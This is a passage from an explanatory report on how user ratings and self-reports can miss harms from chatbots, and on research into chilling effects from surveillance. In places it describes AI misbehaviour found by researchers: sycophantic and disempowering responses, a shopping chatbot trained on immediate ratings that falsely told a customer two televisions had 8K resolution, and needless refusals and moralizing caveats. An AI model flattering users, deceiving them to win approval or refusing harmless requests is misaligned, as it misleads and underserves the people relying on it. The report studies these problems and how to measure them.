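OpenAI later began measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In offline tests, where lower scores are better, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of actual responses and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These A/B tests measured sycophancy directly, which the GPT-4o tests had not done.

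OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for responses that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for responses to mental health problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests built from real conversations that earlier models had not handled well. Some check whether the model refuses harmless requests or adds judgmental caveats, especially on sensitive subjects. Others test emotional reliance among users under 18.

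Anthropic's 2026 tests cover some of the same topics. Anthropic reports evaluating Claude Opus 5 on user wellbeing, child safety, bias and integrity. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

Tests for needless refusals and discouraging answers come closest to measuring chilling effects. A user who asks about drugs and gets a lecture may well decide not to ask another question, but these tests grade the answer without measuring whether the user returns. Tests drawn from real conversations also include few examples of subjects that people avoid, because people rarely discuss them with the model. Developers can write test questions on those subjects themselves, which would show whether the model answers them well when users do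 ask.

### When users approve of conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026, is the largest study of how ratings relate to this kind of harm. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking him, or write every message a user sends to a romantic partner.

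To estimate how common this was, they examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool for analyzing chats without exposing individual users. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's.

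Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, with rates between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

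To measure users' approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential and across topics.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or judgment, for instance by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. It was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that confirmed it.

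The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to rate it poorly. Users who regretted an action later but didn't return to the chat to say so would be missing from these cases.

The ratings also cover whole conversations, so they don't show which response users liked. They also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Because people choose whether to rate, the rated conversations are an unrepresentative sample, and they differ in other ways from the week of ordinary traffic. The researchers found no users in that week who had actually adopted a value judgment that was not their own, but they found enough such cases among the rated conversations to compute an approval rate.

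They then tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to an AI model. They used a Claude model to write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce one. They generated 32 responses to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used another Claude model to judge whether each response was disempowering. They then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring response from samples of up to 32. The choice reflects the reward model's scores more strongly as the sample grows.

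When the reward model picked from larger samples, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, thus did not reproduce users' clear tendency to rate disempowering answers more favorably, but it did not reliably avoid them either. Sharma and colleagues caution that the prompts were artificial and that the model judging the responses sometimes classified similar answers differently for no apparent reason.

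Ratings missed a harm in both the GPT-4o update and this study, though neither measured a chilling effect. The harm arose in conversations that people had, so researchers could find it by reading or classifying transcripts once they knew what to look for. They couldn't find a question that Marta never typed this way, because it wouldn't be in any transcript.

Over the year, a growing share of the rated conversations contained signs that the user was vulnerable, for example in a personal crisis. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable disclosing such things, which would be the opposite of a chilling effect, though the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. Even if the people who give ratings became more open, others could still be keeping silent.

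### Asking for the rating later

A developer could ask users to rate advice after they see how it works out, rather than before. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *RLHS*. They argue that an immediate rating depends on how well the user expects things to go, and that a chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. A rating given in hindsight depends on the actual result, which the chatbot's exaggeration doesn't change.

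Liang and colleagues simulated the results of conversations, because waiting for real results would be slow and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. A second language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would follow, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before judging.

The main test of the method used a shopping chatbot. It could see the features of three products, while the customer could see only some of the information and had to ask for the rest. For training, a large language model played both customer and rater. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the value customers got from their purchases fell. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

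Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. The participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret. They scored the value of each decision as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

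| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to choose the better one. Their second ratings were clearly different. But shopping is an easy case, because the customer has one requirement and soon learns whether the product meets it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations whose consequences unfold over many stages, as they often do with health or a career.

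Later judgments could help with some forms of self-censorship. Marta's colleague may have been content with the general rules on long absences until the company refused her request for leave because she had not known about a rule that covers depression. If she then rated the conversation poorly, training could favor answers that mention such rules unprompted or explain what the user can safely leave out. This would work only if she connected the refusal to the chat and a rater or a simulation took the missing detail into account.

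The method would do little about avoidance. It replaces the scores in the preference formula with better-informed ones, but the developer still compares responses to the same prompt. Unsent prompts add nothing to the loss, and anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A developer could in principle simulate the earlier step, in which a person decides whether to ask. That would require realistic assumptions about who holds back and why, which would have to come from studies of people.

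In the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, because they had no purchase to learn about. Marta might learn from a colleague months later that she had been entitled to full pay during her recovery. She would then have good reason to regret not asking, but no conversation to rate.

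## How far does what people report differ from what they do?

Researchers in several fields compared what people report with a separate record, such as a test score or a usage log. They found that people misjudge how well something worked for them, misremember how much they used it, and act against attitudes they voice. Each of these discrepancies could distort a satisfaction rating or a survey that asks people whether they hold back, but none is itself a chilling effect.

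### Developers misjudged how fast they worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced software developers in early 2025. The developers listed real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

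Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. After completing 246 tasks, they estimated it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it took about 80.

The 19% figure also depends on self-reports, because the developers recorded their own working time, although screen recordings allowed some checks. But they only had to say how long they had spent on a particular task. To estimate the effect of AI, they had to compare that time with how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody had observed. The trial made this comparison by random assignment:

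effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

Screen recordings showed that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and sitting idle. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI. A developer who cares about effort could honestly rate a tool highly even if it slowed them down and they misjudged its effect on their speed.

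The slowdown estimate is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The table gives the estimates from both trials, with 95% confidence intervals for the measured effects where METR reports them.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists, first trial | −39% |
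| Forecast by machine learning experts, first trial | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers, first trial | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards, first trial | −20% |
| Measured, first trial | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured, second trial, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, partly because of what developers said in conversations, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

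The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Selection was again a problem, but here the missing people and tasks were likely those AI helped most. That would make AI look less useful than it was, so METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound.

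METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that nobody can hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI or whether they would have judged the difference correctly.

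People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have meanwhile grown. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value if, for example, someone uses AI to build a data dashboard much faster than usual but the project hardly needs one.

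METR has reasons to doubt the larger reported gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, though they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

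A developer may also be right about their own work but miss the problems it creates for others, such as the time a colleague spends checking the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes automatic work records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

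### Students misjudged how much they learned

When developers use ratings to choose between two models, a misjudgment matters most if it reverses the models' ranking. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports such a reversal between two teaching methods, among 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The two groups swapped methods for a second class, on fluids. The handouts and solutions were identical for both methods.

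At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Students also rated the teaching in lectures higher and were more inclined to want all their physics classes taught that way.

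Deslauriers and colleagues attribute much of this to fluency, or how smoothly the material comes across. Fifteen of the 17 students they interviewed found the active classes disjointed by comparison. Students seem to have taken their struggle as a sign that they were learning little, when it was helping them learn. Students who considered the instructor effective reported about half a standard deviation more learning, and they mostly understood "effective" to mean clear, organized and smooth. Once the researchers accounted for students' ratings of the instructor, the teaching method did not predict how much students felt they had learned.

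The students took the test immediately after class, so the experiment did not measure how much they remembered later. Their scores are still a good comparison with the ratings, because the test had right and wrong answers and its author had not seen the course materials. Deslauriers and colleagues warn that universities relying on student evaluations could end up favoring worse teaching.

The same illusion may raise chatbots' ratings. Marta's colleague, who asked about long absences without mentioning her depression, might read a smooth summary of the general rules and feel fully informed. A chatbot that first asked her several questions might help her more and still get a lower rating. This extrapolates from physics classes, but it fits the experience at Meta, where users tended to give a thumbs-up to concrete answers rather than to clarifying questions. People didn't need to be afraid in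 either case for their ratings to favor the less useful option.

### People misremember what they did

Even simple reports of behavior are often inaccurate. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) found 47 sets of results that included both people's own reports of their phone, social media or other digital media use and automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 participants, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. It was 0.25 for questionnaires about excessive or problematic use, which researchers sometimes treat as a measure of use itself.

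In 49 comparisons, Parry and colleagues could also check the amount people reported against the amount logged. The average report was within 5% of the logged average in only three. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct such reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The logs have faults too, since some count background activity as use and they may miss part of what a person does. The correlations varied widely between studies, for reasons that Parry and colleagues could not identify. They still consider logs the better measure, and recommend that researchers stop treating self-reports as accurate records of behavior.

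Poor memory can make a chilling effect hard to detect in a survey. Suppose that fear of being watched has a true correlation of −0.30 with the number of health questions people ask a chatbot, so the more frightened ask fewer. If people misreport that number as badly as they misreport media use, and their errors are random, a survey would find a correlation of only about

−0.30 × 0.38 = −0.11

Researchers would need roughly seven times as many respondents to detect the chill. But the errors may not be random. Frightened people might be less willing to admit to a health question they did ask, which would make the survey exaggerate the chill. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which the accuracy of people's reports depended on how much media they used, and one in which it depended on their well-being.

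The 0.38 figure may not apply to questions people decide not to ask. Habits repeated throughout the day are especially hard to recall, but Marta could probably remember the one question she dropped.

### People say they value privacy, then give data away

Privacy researchers have long studied the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but readily disclose personal data. Athey, Catalini and colleagues report a field experiment on it in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026; first version 2017). The experiment was part of the rollout of a digital wallet, an app for holding digital currency, to thousands of MIT students.

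Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order in which students saw the available wallets. That order affected which wallet they adopted, often in sharp contrast with their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give up data. Telling students more about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

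The students voiced concern and disclosed anyway, which is the opposite of a chilling effect, where people withhold things they would have liked to say and may voice no concern. Someone who approved of surveillance in a survey but searched less for sensitive subjects would fit this second pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that users who say they worry about privacy have stopped asking sensitive questions.

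The same person could show both patterns. A student who gives up a friend's data for a small reward gains something at once and may not be thinking of any particular reader, while Marta is thinking of her manager. That difference could explain why people sometimes disclose and sometimes hold back, but the MIT experiment did not test it.

The students also may not have contradicted themselves, since a person can value privacy and still consider a reward worth more than one piece of data. But choices that depend on the order of a list are a poor guide to what people value, so the experiment gives no reason to always trust behavior over words. Irrelevant reassurance can also change behavior. If a company put a reassuring but meaningless privacy notice on its chatbot, employees might ask more about their health even though just as many managers could read the logs. The rise in sensitive questions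 would show that employees felt safer, but it wouldn't be evidence that their questions were more private.

### People liked an AI that may have left them worse off elsewhere

Experiments on sycophantic AI come closer to satisfaction ratings, because participants judged an AI system and also answered questions about their lives outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either sided with that person or agreed with the Reddit users, and answered questions as if the conflict were their own. In the other, participants talked with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds about a real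 conflict from their past.

| Change with sycophantic AI, compared with non-sycophantic AI | Reading about a conflict | Discussing a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at quality ratings would have chosen the version that made people less inclined to apologize. A similar preference may have helped the April 2025 GPT-4o update pass its A/B tests.

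Every outcome in the table is self-reported. The researchers asked participants whether they intended to apologize or change their behavior, but did not check whether they did. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that participants were less willing to repair conflicts after a single interaction.

How much of this comes from flattery is uncertain. In the reading experiment, the comparison response told people they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of agreement and criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI for comparison. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation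 with the neutral one did.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

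A separate three-week study assigned 1,364 people either no chatbot or 12 sessions discussing personal matters with one of the three kinds. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where uncritical agreement could do harm. Users of the sycophantic AI consistently found it more understanding and helpful. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI.

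That difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered the measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in how much time people reported spending with others, or in how understood they felt by them. The people who chose between chatbots were also not the people in the three-week study, so we don't know whether those most drawn to the sycophantic AI were the ones who became less satisfied with their friends and families. Participants said which chatbot they wanted to continue with, but the researchers did not observe whether they went on using it.

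Another of their experiments suggests how people could go quiet without being afraid to speak. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, participants were more likely than those who had used the neutral one to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough. If they then said less about it to a friend because they no longer wanted to talk, an observer counting conversations might suspect a chilling effect.

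### What this means for reports about chilling effects

If a company asked its employees whether the logging of chats had changed what they ask, they would have to compare their actual questions with those they would have asked without logging. The developers in METR's study had a similar problem when they estimated how AI had affected their speed, and they thought it had made them faster when it had made them slower. Marta could still report her one dropped question, but an employee who has become slightly more guarded in dozens of questions a week would find the change much harder to judge. A survey that asked only for a general impression would therefore not be strong evidence, whether it found no chill or a large one.

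The errors also have no common direction. Developers overestimated the help they got from AI, students underestimated what they learned in active classes, and reports of media use were too high about as often as too low. Satisfaction ratings could therefore make a chatbot look either better or worse for its users than it is, and a developer would be wrong to assume that true satisfaction is always lower than reported.

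These studies are good evidence that people can sincerely fail to report a loss, but the explanations are ordinary, such as poor memory, the appeal of a smooth lecture or the pleasure of agreement. The studies did not test whether fear of being watched had stopped anyone from asking a question, so they can't establish that a chilling effect occurred or that high ratings hid one.

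## Do people hold back when they think they are being watched?

Some researchers have compared what people looked up online before and after news of government surveillance broke. This captures real behavior, but what people look up can change for many reasons besides fear. Other researchers have run experiments in which they reminded randomly chosen people that someone might be watching. Although experiments can isolate the cause, most have measured survey answers rather than what people do outside the survey.

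### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The public learned that the agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale, partly through a program called PRISM. The surveillance was already happening before the reports, so the main change that month was that many more people knew about it.

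Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used this moment to test whether people became more reluctant to read about terrorism. He took the keywords under "terrorism", such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, and matched them with 48 English Wikipedia articles. He then counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled over 81 million.

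To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney had 415 internet users rate them. The users also rated how likely they would be to avoid a topic if the government was monitoring people online, and the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign that monitoring would deter people, but the average is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the disclosures to 2,249,095 afterwards, or by about 19%. That could also happen if readers had been losing interest all along. An interrupted time series allows for such trends by fitting one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. Penney used this equation:

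Yₜ = β₀ + β₁·time + β₂·intervention + β₃·postslope + εₜ

Yₜ is the total number of views in month t. "Time" numbers the months from 1 to 32. "Intervention" is 0 up to May 2013 and 1 from June 2013 onwards. "Postslope" is 0 up to May 2013 and then counts the months, starting with 1 in June. εₜ is the variation the two lines don't explain. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the monthly growth before the event. β₂ is any sudden change in level at the event, and β₃ is any change in the monthly growth after it.

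For all 48 articles, the estimated sudden drop (β₂) was 995,085 views, about a third of the May 2013 total, and the growth rate did not change significantly. The article on Hamas distorted these figures. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, both months when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza, compared with an average of 71,912 in other months. Without it, the sudden drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and the trend reversed. Views had been rising by 41,421 a month before June 2013 and fell by 26,092 a month afterwards. Penney considers the drop consistent with an immediate chilling effect and the reversal consistent with a lasting one.

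The equation implies a loss that grows every month. By August 2014, the fifteenth month, views were below the level that the earlier line would have reached by

693,617 + 15 × 67,513 ≈ 1.7 million a month

where 67,513 is the difference between the old monthly gain and the new monthly loss. More than 600,000 of those missing views depend on the assumption that readership would otherwise have kept growing by 41,421 a month.

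Something else might have reduced Wikipedia traffic in June 2013, so Penney repeated the analysis for the whole English Wikipedia and for articles people were unlikely to worry about being seen reading, such as those on bridges and port authorities.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 24% | Yes |
| 30 of the most sensitive on terrorism | 26% | Yes |
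| 23 on domestic security | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

Penney subtracted the general drop of 15%, which left a further drop of about 10 percentage points for the terrorism articles. The comparison with the security articles is less clear. The two drops, 26% and 19%, are not far apart, and the fact that only one is statistically significant doesn't show that they differ. The gap widened to 25% against 7% when he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's.

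### A government expert's objections

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over Upstream, a program that taps the internet's main cables. Penney, an expert for Wikimedia, submitted an analysis of the same 48 articles. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan J. Salzberg, to review it, and he called the method "deeply flawed" in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019). Each expert was working for one side in the case, so their arguments deserve more weight than their conclusions.

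Salzberg first looked at the articles one by one. If views had climbed until the disclosures and then dropped, each article should have peaked in May 2013, but only 2 of the 48 did. Seventeen peaked in 2012, 18 between January and April 2013, and 11 after the disclosures.

This is good evidence against a steady climb followed by a steady decline, but it doesn't rule out a drop in June 2013. Views rise and fall with the news, so an article could have its best month in 2012 and still lose readers that June. Of the 48 peaks, 37 came before June 2013, more than the 25 or 26 expected from an even spread over the 32 months. The cluster in early 2013 is a bigger problem for Penney, because four months contained 18 peaks when an even spread would put 6 there. After such a busy spring, views could have dropped sharply just by returning to normal.

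The bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013 was one reason for the busy spring. Views of the article on jihad more than doubled, to over 200,000 a month, and then fell back within a month or two. Penney had removed the Hamas article because of spikes in its views, but he did not account for the bombing in his main analysis.

His equation also allows only one break, in June 2013. If views generally rise before that month and fall after it, the equation will show a significant change in June even if the decline began earlier. Salzberg moved the break to May, and then to April, and the results were still statistically significant.

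Penney (2019) responded to six of these criticisms in *Second Penney Declaration*. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) describes and disputes his reply. According to Salzberg, Penney tested several dates for the break and concluded that June fit best. Salzberg answered that many of these tests were near-duplicates, and that they only compared one single-break model with another.

They also disagreed about whether to add up the views of all the articles. Penney argued that his question concerned the total effect and that analyzing articles separately would add noise. Salzberg found that the estimated average drop was the same either way, but that the evidence for it was weaker when he analyzed the articles separately, and in some cases no longer statistically significant. Views had changed in systematically different ways from article to article, which the total concealed.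 Penney's estimate of the average drop is therefore arithmetically correct, but he was probably too confident in it.

The disclosures also came at the start of summer, when fewer students use Wikipedia. Summer months made up 6 of the 15 months after the disclosures but only 3 of the 17 before. Penney saw no reason to expect large seasonal effects, although a Wikimedia representative had testified that traffic tends to dip in summer.

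Salzberg found another bias in the page counts, which left out views from mobile devices. The mobile share of Wikipedia views grew from about 12% to 32% over the 32 months. Even if people had read the articles just as often throughout, the counted views would have fallen by 23%, from 88 to 68 in every 100. The shift to mobile was too gradual to explain a sudden drop, but it could explain much of the later decline.

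The comparison groups were poor matches too. Views of a good comparison group would have had the same trend as views of the terrorism articles until June 2013, so that a later difference would stand out. Before then, views of the terrorism articles were rising, views of the infrastructure articles were falling, and views of the security and popular articles had no clear trend. The popular group included "Deaths in 2012", which had around 2 million views a month during that year and almost none soon afterwards.

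One of Salzberg's criticisms seems mistaken. He complained that only half of the monthly totals fell within the model's 95% confidence interval, when he thought about 95% should. But a confidence interval around a trend line shows the uncertainty in the line itself, so individual months can often fall outside it.

He also collected views for July 2015 to November 2018. After he adjusted the earlier figures for mobile use, views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their level in 2012 to 2014. This makes a permanent chilling effect unlikely. It is still possible, because terrorist attacks in those years also drew readers to the subject.

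The court's decision did not resolve the statistical dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the judge ruled for the government in December 2019 because Wikimedia lacked standing, meaning the right to bring the case, and because of state secrets. In a press statement carried by Common Dreams (2023) after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, critics of the surveillance still called the chilling effect on Wikipedia users "measurable".

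Views of the terrorism articles fell more than Wikipedia traffic as a whole around mid-2013. Fear of surveillance may well have contributed, but these data can't separate its effect from the effects of a busy spring ending and summer starting. The evidence that the effect lasted is even weaker.

### Google searches and detours

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the same event through Google searches. The 2017 version of their study compared searches for privacy-sensitive, embarrassing and neutral terms in 41 countries, and found that searches fell significantly both for terms that might interest a government and for personally sensitive ones, according to Festic and colleagues. In an earlier version, they found a 5% drop in certain privacy-sensitive searches, according to Penney.

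Marthews and Tucker's study covers far more countries than the Wikipedia analysis, and the neutral terms provide a comparison. But Google published only relative figures for each term, not the number of searches, and the data in the earlier version ended in December 2013. Salzberg also points out that the drop appears smaller and is not statistically significant in one analysis that adjusts for additional variables.

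Some of the missing searches may have moved elsewhere. In a 2020 study that Festic and colleagues cite, Rosso and colleagues examined traffic from 2012 to 2015 to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. They found a strong increase beginning in June 2013. This is some of the best evidence that people reacted to the disclosures, but they reacted by changing search engines and may have kept searching for everything they wanted.

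Sören Preibusch found a shorter reaction in searches on Microsoft's Bing and in the use of Tor, a browser that hides who its users are. Penney reports that people's behavior changed right after the disclosures, but that the changes "faded quickly". Preibusch's data ended in January 2014, and he acknowledged that relying on Bing might have biased his results.

### An experiment with 19 reminders

Only an experiment can rule out other causes, such as a bombing or a summer holiday. Festic and colleagues ran one in September and October 2023 with 827 people representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users in gender, age and education. Every three days for six weeks, each participant received a prompt with a short notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. There were 19 prompts in all.

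At each prompt, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance. On abortion, for example, the ordinary article covered new bans in US states, while the dataveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared their data could be used against them. The researchers told participants that the study was about online news, and the participants they later interviewed had not guessed its real purpose.

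After reading, participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked whether they felt comfortable searching for related information and, if so, to paste in a link they had found. Some topics included a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, which participants could decline to answer if they felt uncomfortable.

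Each person saw both versions over the six weeks, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. They also compared people who happened to get many dataveillance articles with people who got fewer.

| Outcome | Effect within the same person | Association between people |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with sharing an opinion, 1 to 5 | −0.17 points | Not significant |
| Comfort with searching for information | Odds 13% lower | Lower with more exposure |
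| Comfort with disclosing personal information | Odds 23% lower | Not significant |

All three effects within people were statistically significant but small. For someone with an even chance of being comfortable with a search, 13% lower odds mean a chance of about 47% instead of 50%. The effect on sharing opinions was about half the size of the gap between men and women, with women 0.36 points less comfortable.

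The comparison between people relied on small differences in exposure. With 19 prompts and a 70% chance each time, most participants would have received between 11 and 15 dataveillance articles. An experiment in which some people got none and others got 19 would have been a much better test of whether the effects of exposure build up, but Festic and colleagues considered a separate control group unfeasible.

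The reminders barely changed how watched people felt. On a five-point scale, participants averaged 3.77 after the dataveillance articles and 3.69 after the others, since most already felt fairly watched. For two topics, participants felt no more watched after the dataveillance version, and the researchers dropped those topics from the analysis. The two versions of an article also differed in more than the mention of data. A story about women who fear prosecution may upset readers more than one about a new law, and that could also make them uneasy.

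Above all, the experiment measured participants' comfort rather than their everyday behavior. The small acts it recorded, pasting a link and declining a question, took place inside a university survey, and the researchers did not observe what participants searched for or posted in their own time. In later focus groups with 33 participants, some thought they held back more in everyday life than in the survey, because they had trusted the university. Festic and colleagues conclude that the experiment probably underestimated the effect. That may be right, but it depends on people's own accounts of what they hold back, which are not very reliable.

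### Single reminders, from cookie notices to Kazakhstan

Other experiments have used a single reminder of surveillance, including a 2016 study of political expression by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, cites it as evidence that surveillance deters people from exchanging opinions on sensitive topics, but groups it with research on what people intend to do.

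Festic and colleagues report a 2023 experiment in which Stoycheff showed 540 Americans either a cookie notice, as a sign of surveillance, or a sign of content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the cookie notice led to chilling effects. If the result holds up, a cookie notice can make people hold back even without a scandal, and unease about a website is not enough on its own to do so.

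Karpa tested a more direct warning in Kazakhstan, where people have more to fear. In January 2022, the authorities put down mass protests, killing hundreds and arresting thousands. Karpa ran an online survey in November 2023, which 5,025 people completed. Before the questions, each person read one of three randomly assigned texts: ordinary instructions, a reminder that the government could access information about online activity, or an assurance that encryption would keep their answers confidential.

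They then said whether four things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. They could also choose "prefer not to answer", which Karpa used as his measure of self-censorship. The question about work was a check, because nobody had a political reason to avoid it.

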